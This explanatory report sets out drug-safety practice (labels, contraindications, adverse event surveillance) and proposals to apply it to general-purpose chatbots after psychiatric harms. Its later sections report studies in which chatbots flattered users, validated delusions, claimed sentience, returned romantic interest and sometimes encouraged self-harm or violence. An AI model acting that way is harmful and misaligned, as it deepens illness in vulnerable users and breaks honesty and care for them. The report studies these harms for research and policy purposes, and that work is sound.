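# Contraindications and Adverse Event Surveillance for General-Purpose Chatbots

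## How does medicine warn about drugs and watch them after approval?

Pharmacovigilance is the work of finding, assessing and responding to harms from medicines after they go on sale. It complements the drug label, the official document for doctors that lists a drug's uses, its possible harms and its contraindications, which are the conditions or circumstances that rule the drug out. Since 2025, clinicians and policy researchers have proposed borrowing parts of this system for general-purpose chatbots, the conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that companies offer to the public for any use. The proposals followed reports of psychosis and suicide among users. The system of drug warnings and monitoring is about sixty years old, and much of it exists because clinical trials can miss some harms.

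### Why trials miss rare harms

Before a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug, the manufacturer tests it in clinical trials, typically on a few thousand people in total. That is usually enough people to show whether the drug lowers blood pressure, for example, but too few to find a harm that affects one user in ten thousand.

If a drug harms a fraction *p* of the people who take it, the chance that none of *n* people are harmed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the largest *p* that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing no cases. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. After a trial with no events among 3,000 people, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000. If a million people then take the drug, about 1,000 of them could suffer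 a harm that did not appear in the trial.

Trials are usually worse at detecting harms than the rule suggests, because it assumes that investigators would recognise a single case as caused by the drug. Many people have a heart attack or an episode of depression without taking the drug, so investigators have to show that these are more common in the treated group than in the comparison group, which takes many more participants. Trial participants also differ from later users. Investigators tend to leave out pregnant women, very old people and patients with several illnesses, and they follow most participants for months, not years.

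Thalidomide brought this point to public attention. The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for nausea. The drug damaged developing embryos, and about 10,000 children had severe malformations, most visibly of the arms and legs. No government was collecting reports of such harm, and individual doctors raised the alarm, among them Widukind Lenz in Hamburg and William McBride in Sydney. In a short letter to *The Lancet* in December 1961, McBride reported severe malformations in almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken the drug, compared with a usual rate of about 1.5%, and asked whether other readers had seen the same.

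Governments set up reporting systems so that such warnings would not depend on someone happening to write to a journal. Britain opened its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, and the World Health Organization began pooling reports from several countries in 1968. Both collect spontaneous reports, which are accounts of suspected harm that doctors, patients or companies send in without being asked.

### What the label contains

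The label of a US prescription drug, also called the package insert, is a document for prescribers that the manufacturer writes and the FDA approves. It is often dozens of pages long. The FDA set the current layout in *Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug* (2006), and the rules for each part are in title 21, section 201.57, of the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). The boxed warning, if the drug has one, comes first, followed by the indications, doses and dosage forms, contraindications, warnings and precautions, and adverse reactions.

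The indication is the disease or symptom that the drug is approved to treat. For most drugs, the manufacturer must support the indication with substantial evidence of effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled studies, the highest standard of proof on the label. The later parts of the label depend on the indication, because a risk can only be judged acceptable or not against the drug's benefit. The FDA's *Warnings and Precautions, Contraindications, and Boxed Warning Sections of Labeling* (2011), a guidance document for manufacturers, gives the example of nausea or itching, which may warrant a warning for a hay fever drug but not for a cancer drug. Doctors may also prescribe a drug for uses outside its indication, and the FDA can require a warning about such a use if it is common and dangerous.

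A boxed warning is the most prominent warning the FDA can require. It usually concerns death or serious injury. The evidence ordinarily has to come from patients, but serious toxicity in animals can suffice when no clinical data exist. Some boxed warnings describe a reaction so serious relative to the drug's benefit that doctors have to weigh it before prescribing. Others describe a serious reaction that doctors can prevent, for example by choosing patients carefully or monitoring them. The FDA also uses boxed warnings for drugs it approved only with restrictions on distribution or use.

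A contraindication is stronger than a warning. It means that doctors should not use the drug in a particular situation because the risk "clearly outweighs any possible therapeutic benefit". The situation may be an illness, a pregnancy, an age group or the use of a second drug that interacts badly with the first. Manufacturers must list known hazards and leave out theoretical ones. For instance, they must not list allergy to a drug if nobody has demonstrated severe allergic reactions to it. If a drug has no known contraindications, the manufacturer must print "None".

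For harms that doctors have already observed, the FDA ordinarily accepts a contraindication only if the causal link is well established and the risk in that situation exceeds any potential benefit to any patient. A drug that harms most people with kidney disease but saves a few of them would not meet the second condition.

The agency interprets "known" somewhat loosely. It also accepts a contraindication for a reaction that no patient has yet had if there are data to support it, such as birth defects in animals or the record of closely related drugs. It rejects contraindications based on theory alone.

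Warnings and precautions need much less. Once there is "reasonable evidence" that a drug causes a harm important enough to affect treatment, the manufacturer must add a warning, and need not wait for proof. The FDA's guidance gives seven things to consider in judging whether the evidence is reasonable:

- how often people report the event;
- whether it was more frequent in the treated group than in the comparison groups of controlled trials;
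- whether higher doses bring more of it;
- whether it fits what pharmacologists know of the drug;
- whether the timing fits;
- whether the event stopped when the patient stopped the drug (a "dechallenge") and came back when the patient resumed it (a "rechallenge");
- whether related drugs cause the same thing.

The guidance does not weight these or say how many must be present, so the reviewer has to judge. It is stricter about wording. Manufacturers should avoid phrases such as "use with caution", which give a doctor no specific action to take, and should name one instead, such as lowering the dose or testing more often.

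The adverse reactions section is a long list of undesirable effects that the manufacturer has "some basis" to believe the drug caused. For effects seen in trials, the manufacturer gives the rate alongside the placebo rate where possible. Reactions known from spontaneous reports go in a separate list, which matters because the number of people who took the drug is known in a trial but not for these reports.

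Because the thresholds differ, a drug can carry a warning for years before there are grounds for a contraindication, and for many drugs those grounds never emerge. Once there is enough evidence to update a label, a manufacturer can use a procedure called "changes being effected" to do so before the FDA approves the change. The FDA (2008) limited this procedure to newly acquired information and to cases with sufficient evidence that the drug causes the harm, so a company cannot use it to add every conceivable risk as legal protection.

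### From one report to a withdrawal

Drug safety specialists distinguish between adverse events and adverse reactions. An adverse event is any harmful occurrence during or after use of a drug, whatever the cause, so a patient who breaks a leg while taking an antibiotic has had one. An adverse reaction is an event that someone reasonably suspects the drug caused. *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), the European Medicines Agency's edition of an international standard, requires "a reasonable possibility" of a causal link. However, when a doctor or patient reports an event unprompted, regulators treat it as a suspected reaction even if that person gives no opinion about the cause, presumably because people seldom report events they think are irrelevant.

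Cerivastatin shows the rest of the process. Bayer launched it in the United States in 1998 under the name Baycol. It was a statin, a type of cholesterol-lowering drug, and doctors already knew that statins could in rare cases cause rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle that releases large amounts of protein into the blood and can cause kidney failure.

Suppose a hospital doctor admits a 72-year-old woman who takes cerivastatin and has severe muscle pain and dark urine, and she dies of kidney failure. Under today's standard, the doctor's report is valid if it has an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected product and an event. The patient's age and sex can be enough to make her identifiable, without her name. If any of the four elements is missing, the company or regulator that received the account should try to obtain it, and the account does not qualify as a report until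 then.

EMA's *Reporting suspected side effects* (2026) asks people to report a suspected side effect even if they cannot tell whether the medicine caused it, and even if the leaflet already lists it. Patients, relatives and health professionals can all report, either to the regulator or to the manufacturer.

Manufacturers must pass reports on to the regulator, and expedited reports must arrive within 15 calendar days. Countries differ on which cases qualify, but the usual criteria are that the event is serious and unexpected. "Serious" covers death, danger to life, a hospital stay, lasting disability, birth defects and other medically important events, which the EMA guideline says include the development of dependency. "Unexpected" means that the label does not mention the event. Even if the label lists a reaction, a death from it counts as unexpected unless the label also says the reaction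 can be fatal. The woman's case would therefore be expedited if the label mentioned rhabdomyolysis but did not say it could be fatal.

This system depends on companies reporting adverse events. PharmTech (2026) reported that in March 2026 the FDA cited three unreported deaths, one of them a suicide, in a case over the active ingredient in the diabetes and weight-loss drugs Ozempic and Wegovy.

Next, trained staff translate the doctor's account into standard terms from MedDRA, an international medical dictionary. Coding makes millions of reports searchable but loses some accuracy. One coder might enter the woman's illness as "rhabdomyolysis", while another, working from a vaguer letter, might enter "muscle pain" and "kidney failure". The coded illness may also be unconfirmed. *Postvaccine Hepatitis Reports More Often Serious in Children vs Adults* (McCormick, 2026) described an analysis of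 vaccine reports that counted any report coded "hepatitis", whether or not a doctor had confirmed the disease.

The coded report then enters a database. Four of them recur in the literature on drug safety.

| Database | Who runs it | Reports since | What it collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow Card | The UK medicines regulator (MHRA) | 1964 | Suspected reactions to medicines and vaccines, and problems with medical devices |
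| VigiBase | Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, for the World Health Organization | 1968 | Reports that national centres around the world pass on |
| FAERS | The FDA | Late 1960s | Events with drugs and therapeutic biologics, and medication errors |
| VAERS | The FDA and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | 1990 | Events after vaccination, whatever the reporter believes about the cause |

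In March 2026 the FDA launched a single platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), to replace FAERS, VAERS and several smaller systems. The agency receives about 6 million reports a year across its products, according to *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS* from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. It used to publish them quarterly and now publishes them in real time. CIDRAP noted that the FDA had not explained how it would check the credibility of reports published so quickly. Most published research still refers to FAERS and VAERS.

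One report of kidney failure in a 72-year-old woman proves little, because kidney failure at that age can have many causes. Analysts therefore search the database for signals, meaning information that suggests a new or changed link between a product and a harm and is strong enough to deserve investigation. They use statistical tests to check whether a harm makes up an unusually large share of one drug's reports, and experienced reviewers also read cases. The FDA publishes a list of the signals it finds this way, *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*. A drug's presence on the list means only that the FDA is looking into it.

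Surveillance at this stage is weak because it lacks a denominator, the number of people who took the drug. McCormick noted that VAERS has no count of doses given, so it cannot show how risky any vaccine is. The count of harms is also incomplete. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that a median of 94% of adverse reactions went unreported.

In a 2002 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, three FDA reviewers, Judy Staffa, Jennifer Chang and Lanh Green, divided the reports of fatal rhabdomyolysis for each statin by its number of US prescriptions. Cerivastatin had 31 reported deaths in about 9.8 million prescriptions, or 3.16 per million. Lovastatin had the next highest rate, at 0.19 per million, and other statins had rates as low as 0.04. Such comparisons are always imperfect because doctors may report more readily about a drug that is new or in the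 news, but a gap of at least sixteenfold is hard to explain by reporting habits.

The same figures amount to one reported death for roughly every 317,000 prescriptions, so the trials had little chance of detecting the risk. If each prescription had gone to a different patient, by the rule of three a trial would have needed about 950,000 people for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such death. Many deaths probably went unreported, so the true rate was higher, but still too low for an ordinary trial to detect.

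After detecting a signal, reviewers assess it by reading the individual cases, looking for other explanations and weighing the kinds of evidence listed in the FDA's guidance. For cerivastatin, several of these kinds of evidence suggested that the drug was causing the injury. Related drugs caused the same injury, and reports of deaths came disproportionately from patients on high doses. Of the 31 people who died, 12 had also been taking gemfibrozil, another drug for blood fats. Janne Backman and colleagues later found a mechanism. In their 2002 experiment on healthy volunteers, gemfibrozil raised the amount of cerivastatin in the blood more than fivefold on average.

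The last stage is action, which for cerivastatin came in steps. In December 1999 the label gained a contraindication against taking it with gemfibrozil. Reports of deaths continued, including among patients who weren't taking gemfibrozil, and in August 2001 Bayer withdrew the drug from the US market. The decision was easier because patients could take other statins instead.

The system did reveal a harm too rare for trials to detect, and the drug left the market, but the process was slow. In 2004, Bruce Psaty and colleagues reported, based on company documents that had emerged in litigation, that Bayer had received several reports of the interaction with gemfibrozil within about 100 days of the launch. The contraindication appeared more than a year later.

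### General-purpose chatbots

A general-purpose chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on text to produce plausible replies, and people use the same product to draft a contract or talk through a divorce. It has no indication, or approved medical use, and no prescriber. Bockting, Vasilakos and Figueroa (2026), in *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives*, note that developers presumably designed these systems for tasks such as summarising and translating, but that emotional support and companionship may now be their most common use. They call for a public register of adverse events, like those for drugs, open to health professionals, consumers and relatives. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *An Echo Chamber of One*, suggest that regulators such as the MHRA could log mental health harms linked to AI much as they log side effects. They think formal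 recognition of AI-associated psychosis might prompt regulators to start. The term is a descriptive name for psychotic symptoms that appear or worsen in connection with chatbot use. The idea of adverse event reporting also has support outside psychiatry. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at the request of the state's governor, recommend it for advanced AI in general because even perfectly designed safety policies will not prevent every serious harm. They add that regulators may already have the powers to act on many of the reports.

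## What harms have been linked to chatbots, and how often do they occur?

A register of chatbot harms, which some have proposed, would need to specify what people should report. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites a list of 21 negative psychological effects that Chandra and colleagues compiled from a survey of users and workshops with experts. The list includes over-reliance, emotional attachment, social withdrawal and existential crises. Many people who have never used a chatbot also experience these, so an investigator could learn little from a single report. Most of the evidence on users concerns a few severe harms, especially psychosis.

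### Kinds of severe harm

People with psychosis lose touch with reality and may have delusions (fixed beliefs that contrary evidence does not change), hallucinations or disorganised thinking. Most cases linked to chatbots involve delusions, and Au Yeung and colleagues list three common themes: a spiritual awakening or hidden truth about reality, a conscious or godlike AI, and romantic love that the user believes the chatbot returns. Chatbot use may also worsen mania, a state of abnormally high energy in which people sleep little and often have inflated ideas of their abilities.

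*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who, after long sessions with a chatbot, believed she could communicate with her dead brother. The chatbot encouraged the belief and assured her that she was not crazy. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) points out that she was also short of sleep and taking a prescription stimulant, both of which can contribute to psychosis. Other possible causes like these are common in the case reports. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the patient's doctors considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors and not the main cause.

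Suicide has drawn the most press coverage, particularly the deaths of two American teenagers, Sewell Setzer III, who used Character.AI, and Adam Raine, who used ChatGPT. People other than the user can also be harmed. Olisaeloka and colleagues mention an alleged murder-suicide, in which a man whose paranoia had grown alongside his chatbot use killed his mother and then himself. Becker's Behavioral Health reports in *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* that a forensic psychiatrist in Sacramento evaluated about 30 people facing violent felony charges in one year, and that chatbot use had intensified delusions before the crime in two of them.

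There is less evidence on eating disorders. Au Yeung and colleagues cite early work on health records suggesting that chatbot use may have worsened some cases.

Bad medical advice can cause physical injury. In 2025, Audrey Eichenberger and colleagues described a 60-year-old man who consulted ChatGPT about cutting chloride from his diet and then replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He developed bromide poisoning and spent three weeks in hospital. His symptoms included paranoia and hallucinations, so someone who coded only the symptoms could have misclassified the case as AI-associated psychosis.

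Other harms build up slowly and may leave nothing alarming in the chat log. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* lists compulsive use, disrupted sleep, withdrawal from other people and attention that narrows around the chatbot. Dependence counts as a serious event for medicines, but it is harder to establish in chatbot users because heavy use can also mean that they find the product useful.

### The Vanderbilt study

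Clinicians differ in how often they report seeing patients with harms linked to chatbots. More than 100 therapists and psychiatrists told *The New York Times* about their experiences with patients' chatbot use, which were mostly negative. A psychologist at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville reported seven patients in one year whose delusions had escalated, according to Becker's Behavioral Health. But in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), the psychiatrist John Torous said he had expected a wave of patients at his Boston clinic that never came.

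Zachary Bergson, Julia Sheffield and colleagues at Vanderbilt tried to count cases of AI psychosis in a preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, and published the study in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026. They searched the electronic records of 215,712 patients who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026 for keywords such as "ChatGPT" and "AI". After discarding irrelevant matches and patients without a diagnosis of psychosis, they had 187 visits by 73 patients. Three raters read the notes and sorted the patients into three groups.

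| Group | Patients | In a first psychotic episode |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot use made symptoms worse (AI-associated psychosis) | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| Delusions about AI, with no recorded chatbot use | 28 | 8 (29%) |
| Routine chatbot use, such as finding recipes | 17 | 3 (18%) |

The raters then classified the chatbot's role in each of the 28 cases of AI-associated psychosis, using four categories that Torous and two others had proposed. A catalyst sets off symptoms in someone who had none. An amplifier worsens existing symptoms by reinforcing distorted ideas, and a co-author develops a harmful story with the user over many exchanges. The chatbot can also be the object of the delusion, as when a patient believes it is alive.

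The raters judged the chatbot to be an amplifier in 18 cases, the object in six and a catalyst in three. *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые* (Лищук, 2026) lists the chatbot as a co-author in the remaining case, while *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) lists that case as unclassified. Nobody has validated the categories clinically, and the raters worked from notes that doctors had written for other purposes. A patient with no recorded symptoms before using a chatbot may have had symptoms that no doctor saw.

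The three groups differed in their share of first episodes, but not significantly in their history of psychiatric hospital stays, medication or suicide attempts. Among the patients with AI-associated psychosis, 17 were in a first episode and 11 were not, compared with 3 and 14 among the routine users. This gives an odds ratio of (17 × 14) / (11 × 3), or about 7.2.

An association is likely, but the odds ratio is very uncertain because there were so few patients. The standard error of its logarithm, calculated from the four patient counts, is √(1/17 + 1/11 + 1/3 + 1/14), or 0.74. This gives a 95% confidence interval from about 1.7 to 31. The three routine users in a first episode account for more than half of the sum under the root. If five of the 17 first-episode patients had been routine users instead of three, the odds ratio would have been 3.7.

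In Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), Sheffield suggested that people may turn to chatbots as psychosis begins because they are "hungry for answers" about their strange experiences. Lee suggests instead that doctors interview first-episode patients at greater length and so may record more of their chatbot use. A longer interview should also turn up routine use, which would weaken Lee's explanation. However, a doctor looking for the cause of a new illness has more reason to record a disturbing chatbot conversation than a routine one.

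### Why 0.013% is not a rate among users

The 28 patients are 0.013%, or about one in 7,700, of the 215,712 people who received mental health care at one medical centre. This is not the risk of using a chatbot, because the 215,712 include people who never used one, and the number who did is unknown. Diel, Weber and colleagues wrote in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* (October 2026) that researchers still lacked a naturalistic description of how patients with mental disorders use chatbots.

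The numerator is probably too low. Bergson and colleagues could find a case only if the clinician had asked about chatbots or the patient had mentioned them, and the clinician had recorded it. Most clinicians did not ask routinely. The search also left out people who never sought treatment and patients harmed in other ways, such as those with an eating disorder but no psychosis.

As an illustration, if half of the patients used chatbots and clinicians recorded one in ten of the cases among them, the rate among users would be 0.26%, twenty times the published figure. The rate among chatbot users in general could still be far lower, because most of them are not psychiatric patients. OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week does not measure this rate, because it counts signs of illness whether or not the chatbot contributed to them.

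The timing of the cases is also hard to interpret. Psychiatric News noted that 24 of the 28 came after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model with a documented tendency to flatter users. About 57% of the study period fell after the release, so a constant monthly rate would have produced about 16 cases. But ChatGPT grew from about 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to 900 million by February 2026. Clinicians had also begun to hear of AI-associated psychosis by 2025, and were presumably more likely to ask about it. Either change could explain the eight extra cases even if GPT-4o had no effect, and we cannot tell from the date of a visit which model the patient had used.

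In a similar, earlier study, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard and two colleagues searched the psychiatric notes of nearly 54,000 patients for mentions of chatbots. Østergaard had suggested in 2023 that chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. According to a summary by Olisaeloka and colleagues, 38 patients had documented harm from chatbot use, most commonly delusions, suicidality and self-harm. That is about 0.07% of the patients, five times the Vanderbilt figure, but the Danish team counted several kinds of harm and the Vanderbilt team only psychosis. Both studies relied on what clinicians had chosen to record.

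### Reports from families and the press

Other researchers have started with reports of harm. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed forms sent to the Human Line Project, a support group, between August 2025 and February 2026. After removing duplicates and reports with too little detail, they had 185 reports, 95 from users themselves and 90 from relatives, partners and others. These are the closest equivalent so far to the spontaneous reports that drug regulators collect.

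Clinicians working in pairs judged that 102 of the reports (55%) described delusions, most often grandiose. In 47 of these, the user believed the AI was conscious, and in 50 the chatbot had reportedly validated the user's beliefs. Isolation was the most common consequence (57%), followed by the breakdown of a relationship (33%). A sixth of the reports mentioned a lost job, and four reports described a death by suicide. Only 32% recorded an earlier mental illness, and 6% an earlier psychotic disorder.

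The figures depend heavily on who was reporting. Relatives and partners mentioned isolation 54 percentage points more often than users did, and loss of insight 38 points more often. Morrin and colleagues suggest that people in the middle of a delusion may not recognise it, although families may also report only the more severe cases. Unlike the form for users, the form for relatives asked directly about isolation. The clinicians agreed only moderately on whether a report described a delusion.

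People who contact a support group have already decided that a chatbot harmed them. Morrin and colleagues call their results preliminary signal detection and do not estimate how common the harms are.

In *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) searched Google News and found 71 articles about 36 cases, published between September 2025 and January 2026. Of the 61 articles with a clearly coded outcome, 35 (57%) reported a death by suicide and 12 a psychiatric hospital stay. Where the outcome was known, 19 of 21 articles about minors described a death, compared with 17 of 35 about adults.

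These percentages count articles, so a death that ten newspapers covered counts ten times. Lawsuits also affect which cases get covered. Of the 45 articles that Chung and colleagues coded for legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit, and reporters can get names, documents and chat transcripts from a court complaint. Only one article relied mainly on police or medical documents, and only four of the 71 articles mentioned any explanation other than the chatbot.

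Suicide was the outcome in more than half of the coded press articles but in only 2% of the reports to the support group. This difference comes almost entirely from how cases reach each source. Reporters cover deaths, while many people who contact a support group are living with the consequences of a delusion or trying to help someone who is. A regulator that relied on either source alone would badly misjudge which harm was most common.

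### What delusional users and chatbots write to each other

Moore and colleagues collected chat logs from 19 users who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. They found some through the Human Line Project and others through journalists or a public appeal. The logs held 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The researchers read samples and drew up 28 codes for what a message might contain, such as the chatbot claiming to be sentient or the user expressing suicidal thoughts. They then used a Gemini model to apply the codes to every message. In a sample of 560 checks, its codes matched the majority judgment of human reviewers 78% of the time.

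The model marked 15.5% of the users' messages as delusional. It found a claim or implication of sentience in 21.2% of the chatbots' messages, and some form of sycophancy, meaning agreement and flattery, in more than 70%. The sycophancy figure includes "reflective summary", in which the chatbot restates what the user has written to signal understanding. Counsellors do this too, and so do chatbots when someone asks for help with a cover letter. Moore and colleagues had no logs from unharmed users, so there is no way to tell whether 70% is unusual. A more informative finding is that 37.5% of the chatbots' messages attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas.

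When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest in return within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations continued, on average, more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side as after other messages. Moore and colleagues could not determine whether romantic messages prolong conversations or whether the most attached users both write them and stay longer.

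The chatbots responded inconsistently to users in crisis. The researchers confirmed by hand that 69 messages expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, but encouraged or facilitated it in 10%. Users wrote about violence against others in 82 messages. Moore and colleagues give two figures for how often the chatbots encouraged it, 17% in one passage and a third in others. Even the lower figure is alarming, although the researchers chose these logs because something had gone wrong.

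### How a chatbot could make an illness worse

Most proposed explanations combine sycophancy with some vulnerability in the user. Au Yeung and colleagues trace sycophancy to a stage of training in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model to produce answers that score well. Raters tend to prefer answers that match their own beliefs, correct or not, so the training rewards agreement. Human-like features add to the effect, because people trust a system more when it has a voice or refers to itself as "I".

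Olisaeloka and colleagues describe how chatbot use and odd beliefs could reinforce each other. Someone starts using a chatbot for work or study, finds it helpful and moves on to personal or philosophical questions. A lonely person may come to rely on it and share odd ideas that a friend would question. The chatbot agrees and may also invent facts that seem to support the ideas, which the user then brings to the next conversation as evidence. Lack of sleep makes this worse, as does isolation, because fewer people are around to object. Augustin and colleagues call this an "amplification spiral", according to *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review.

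The technical half of this account is well supported. Au Yeung and colleagues describe a simulation of mental health conversations modelled on cases reported in the press. Every chatbot reinforced delusions to some degree, and on average they offered a safety intervention in only about 40% of the turns that called for one. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* summarises a test in which three versions of ChatGPT often replied inappropriately, although GPT-5 did better than the free version.

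There is much less evidence that such replies make people ill. Researchers wrote the prompts in these tests, so there were no patients whose beliefs could change. *The Parallel Consultation* concludes that the existing evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. An experiment could in principle establish this, but no ethics committee would let researchers assign people in early psychosis to a flattering chatbot.

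### Would the illness have occurred anyway?

Sceptics can argue that chatbots only supply the content of delusions that would have developed without them. Delusions have always drawn on people's surroundings. A classic 1919 paper described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them. Caldwell and Ho (2025), in *Machine madness*, observe that delusions often reflect wider themes in society, and AI is now one of them. The Vanderbilt study gives the sceptics some support, since as many patients had delusions about AI with no recorded chatbot use (28) as had AI-associated psychosis. Some of these 28 may have used chatbots without telling their doctors, but a person can learn enough about AI from the news to build a delusion around it.

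Coincidence alone would also produce many cases in which psychosis follows chatbot use. Hannah Jongsma and colleagues pooled studies from 2002 to 2017 and estimated that about 27 in 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder each year. At that rate, roughly 240,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would develop one each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on them. Many would have used it in the weeks before, and some would have talked to it about their delusions.

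Psychosis could also lead to heavy chatbot use, rather than the other way around. People in the early stages of psychosis often sleep badly and withdraw from friends, and a chatbot is available at any hour. A family that sees heavy use followed by a breakdown might blame the chatbot, when the illness had led to the heavy use. Olisaeloka and colleagues consider this equally plausible, and add that the heavy use could then make the illness worse.

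Au Yeung and colleagues note that hallucinations and disorganised speech, which are common in established psychotic disorders, seldom appear in the reported cases. This could support the view that chatbots do more than supply the content of delusions, since a chatbot that affects users' beliefs would be expected to produce this pattern. But selective reporting would be expected to produce it too, because a strange belief stands out in a chat log and a hallucination may not appear there at all.

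The sceptical argument is strongest for people who seemed well before they began using a chatbot, but the Vanderbilt raters placed only three of their 28 patients in that category. In 18, they judged that the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms. Even if those patients were ill first, the chatbot could still have harmed them. If a chatbot keeps agreeing with a delusion, the delusion could last longer and do more damage than if it had faded or a friend had persuaded the person to see a doctor. Drug labels warn about medicines that worsen an existing disease as well as those that cause a new one.

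## Which people should be advised not to use a chatbot?

In *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (Psychiatric Times, 2025), Allen Frances, an emeritus professor of psychiatry at Duke University, and Ramos wrote that chatbots "should be contraindicated for suicidal patients". They reasoned that a system that tends to validate whatever users write could strengthen suicidal thoughts and turn an impulse into an act. They also want screening questionnaires to filter out other vulnerable people, including those with psychosis, grandiose ideas, violent thoughts, fanatical beliefs or few social contacts.

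Frances and Ramos use drug regulation as their model, but their evidence would not satisfy a drug regulator. They searched academic databases and the press for reports from November 2024 to July 2025, and they call the result "necessarily anecdotal". Many of the incidents involve Character.AI and Replika, which people use mainly for role-play and companionship. Others come from tests in which an adult posed as a patient.

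In 2024, Elaine Nsoesie of Boston University and Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT proposed another idea borrowed from medicine, a "responsible-use label" for AI in health care. Ghassemi explains in MIT News' *3 Questions* that the label should state when, where and how a model is meant to be used. It would list the training data as "ingredients", along with completed studies, possible side effects, and approved and unapproved uses. Developers and the organisations deploying a model would write the label, and government agencies could check it before anyone used the model on patients.

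Ghassemi thinks flexible generative models need more explicit directions for use than models that predict a single outcome. For example, a hospital might use a model to turn clinical notes into billing codes, and the model's label could disclose a bias towards overbilling. Nobody should then use the same model to decide which patients see a specialist, even though it would produce an answer. This approach restricts uses rather than excluding groups of people.

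It is easier to decide who should not use a product when it has one purpose. *SMART*, a 2026 template for documenting clinical AI, includes a field for contraindications. Its worked example is a model that predicts flare-ups of a chronic lung disease in adults aged 40 or over, so the completed template rules out children and anyone without a confirmed diagnosis. A general-purpose chatbot has no target group to base such exclusions on.

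The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) names several groups at particular risk: adolescents, people with anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder, people prone to disordered thinking, socially isolated people, and people in poor or rural areas with little access to care. It does not advise any of these groups to avoid chatbots altogether. It advises everyone against using a chatbot in place of a qualified professional, although one may be suitable as a supplement to ongoing therapy.

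### Do distressed users benefit?

For a contraindication, the FDA requires a well-established causal link and a risk greater than any potential benefit to any patient, while a warning requires only reasonable evidence of a causal link. A general-purpose chatbot has no single approved use, so its benefits include help with a job application or a letter to a landlord, which a person with schizophrenia may need as much as anyone. In the Vanderbilt study, 17 patients with psychosis used chatbots routinely, with no link between that use and worse symptoms recorded in their notes.

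There is some evidence of emotional benefit too. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, compared ChatGPT, a therapy app and no intervention among 147 adults. They asked the ChatGPT group to have nine conversations over three weeks about whatever was bothering them. Depression scores on a standard questionnaire fell by 0.44 standard deviations more in this group than in the control group (P = 0.02), a small to moderate effect.

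This result is fragile. The comparison was exploratory, and the researchers did not correct for testing four outcomes. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, would have required a P value below 0.0125. The difference on a second depression scale was only 0.12 standard deviations, and neither anxiety nor well-being improved significantly. Participants also knew which group they were in.

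More importantly for a label, Kuta and colleagues excluded anyone receiving psychiatric treatment, to reduce the risk of distress. They reported no adverse events, but the ChatGPT group had only 60 people, so by the rule of three, a harm affecting 5% of users could have been missed.

Larger trials exist for chatbots built to deliver cognitive behavioural therapy. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, a 2026 meta-analysis, pooled ten studies with 1,301 participants and found that depression improved by 0.40 standard deviations. Anxiety, measured in eight studies, did not improve. These products guide users through an established therapy, so these results may not apply to open-ended conversations with ChatGPT.

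Surveys of users are mostly favourable. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2026), applied psychology students and members of the public generally considered chatbots helpful for their mental health and seldom reported bad experiences. But people can feel helped without improving, and people badly harmed by a chatbot may be less likely to answer a survey. Most of the students would not recommend chatbots for mental health support.

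Psychotherapy outpatients in Germany were less positive about using chatbots in a crisis. Diel and colleagues surveyed 812 of them, of whom 245 had consulted a chatbot about their mental health. Of the 197 who answered a question about crises, 121 had used a chatbot in one. Only 39 of these (32%) found it helpful, and the other 82 chose "yes but not helpful". The question had no separate answer for a chatbot that made the crisis worse, so the 82 could include such cases.

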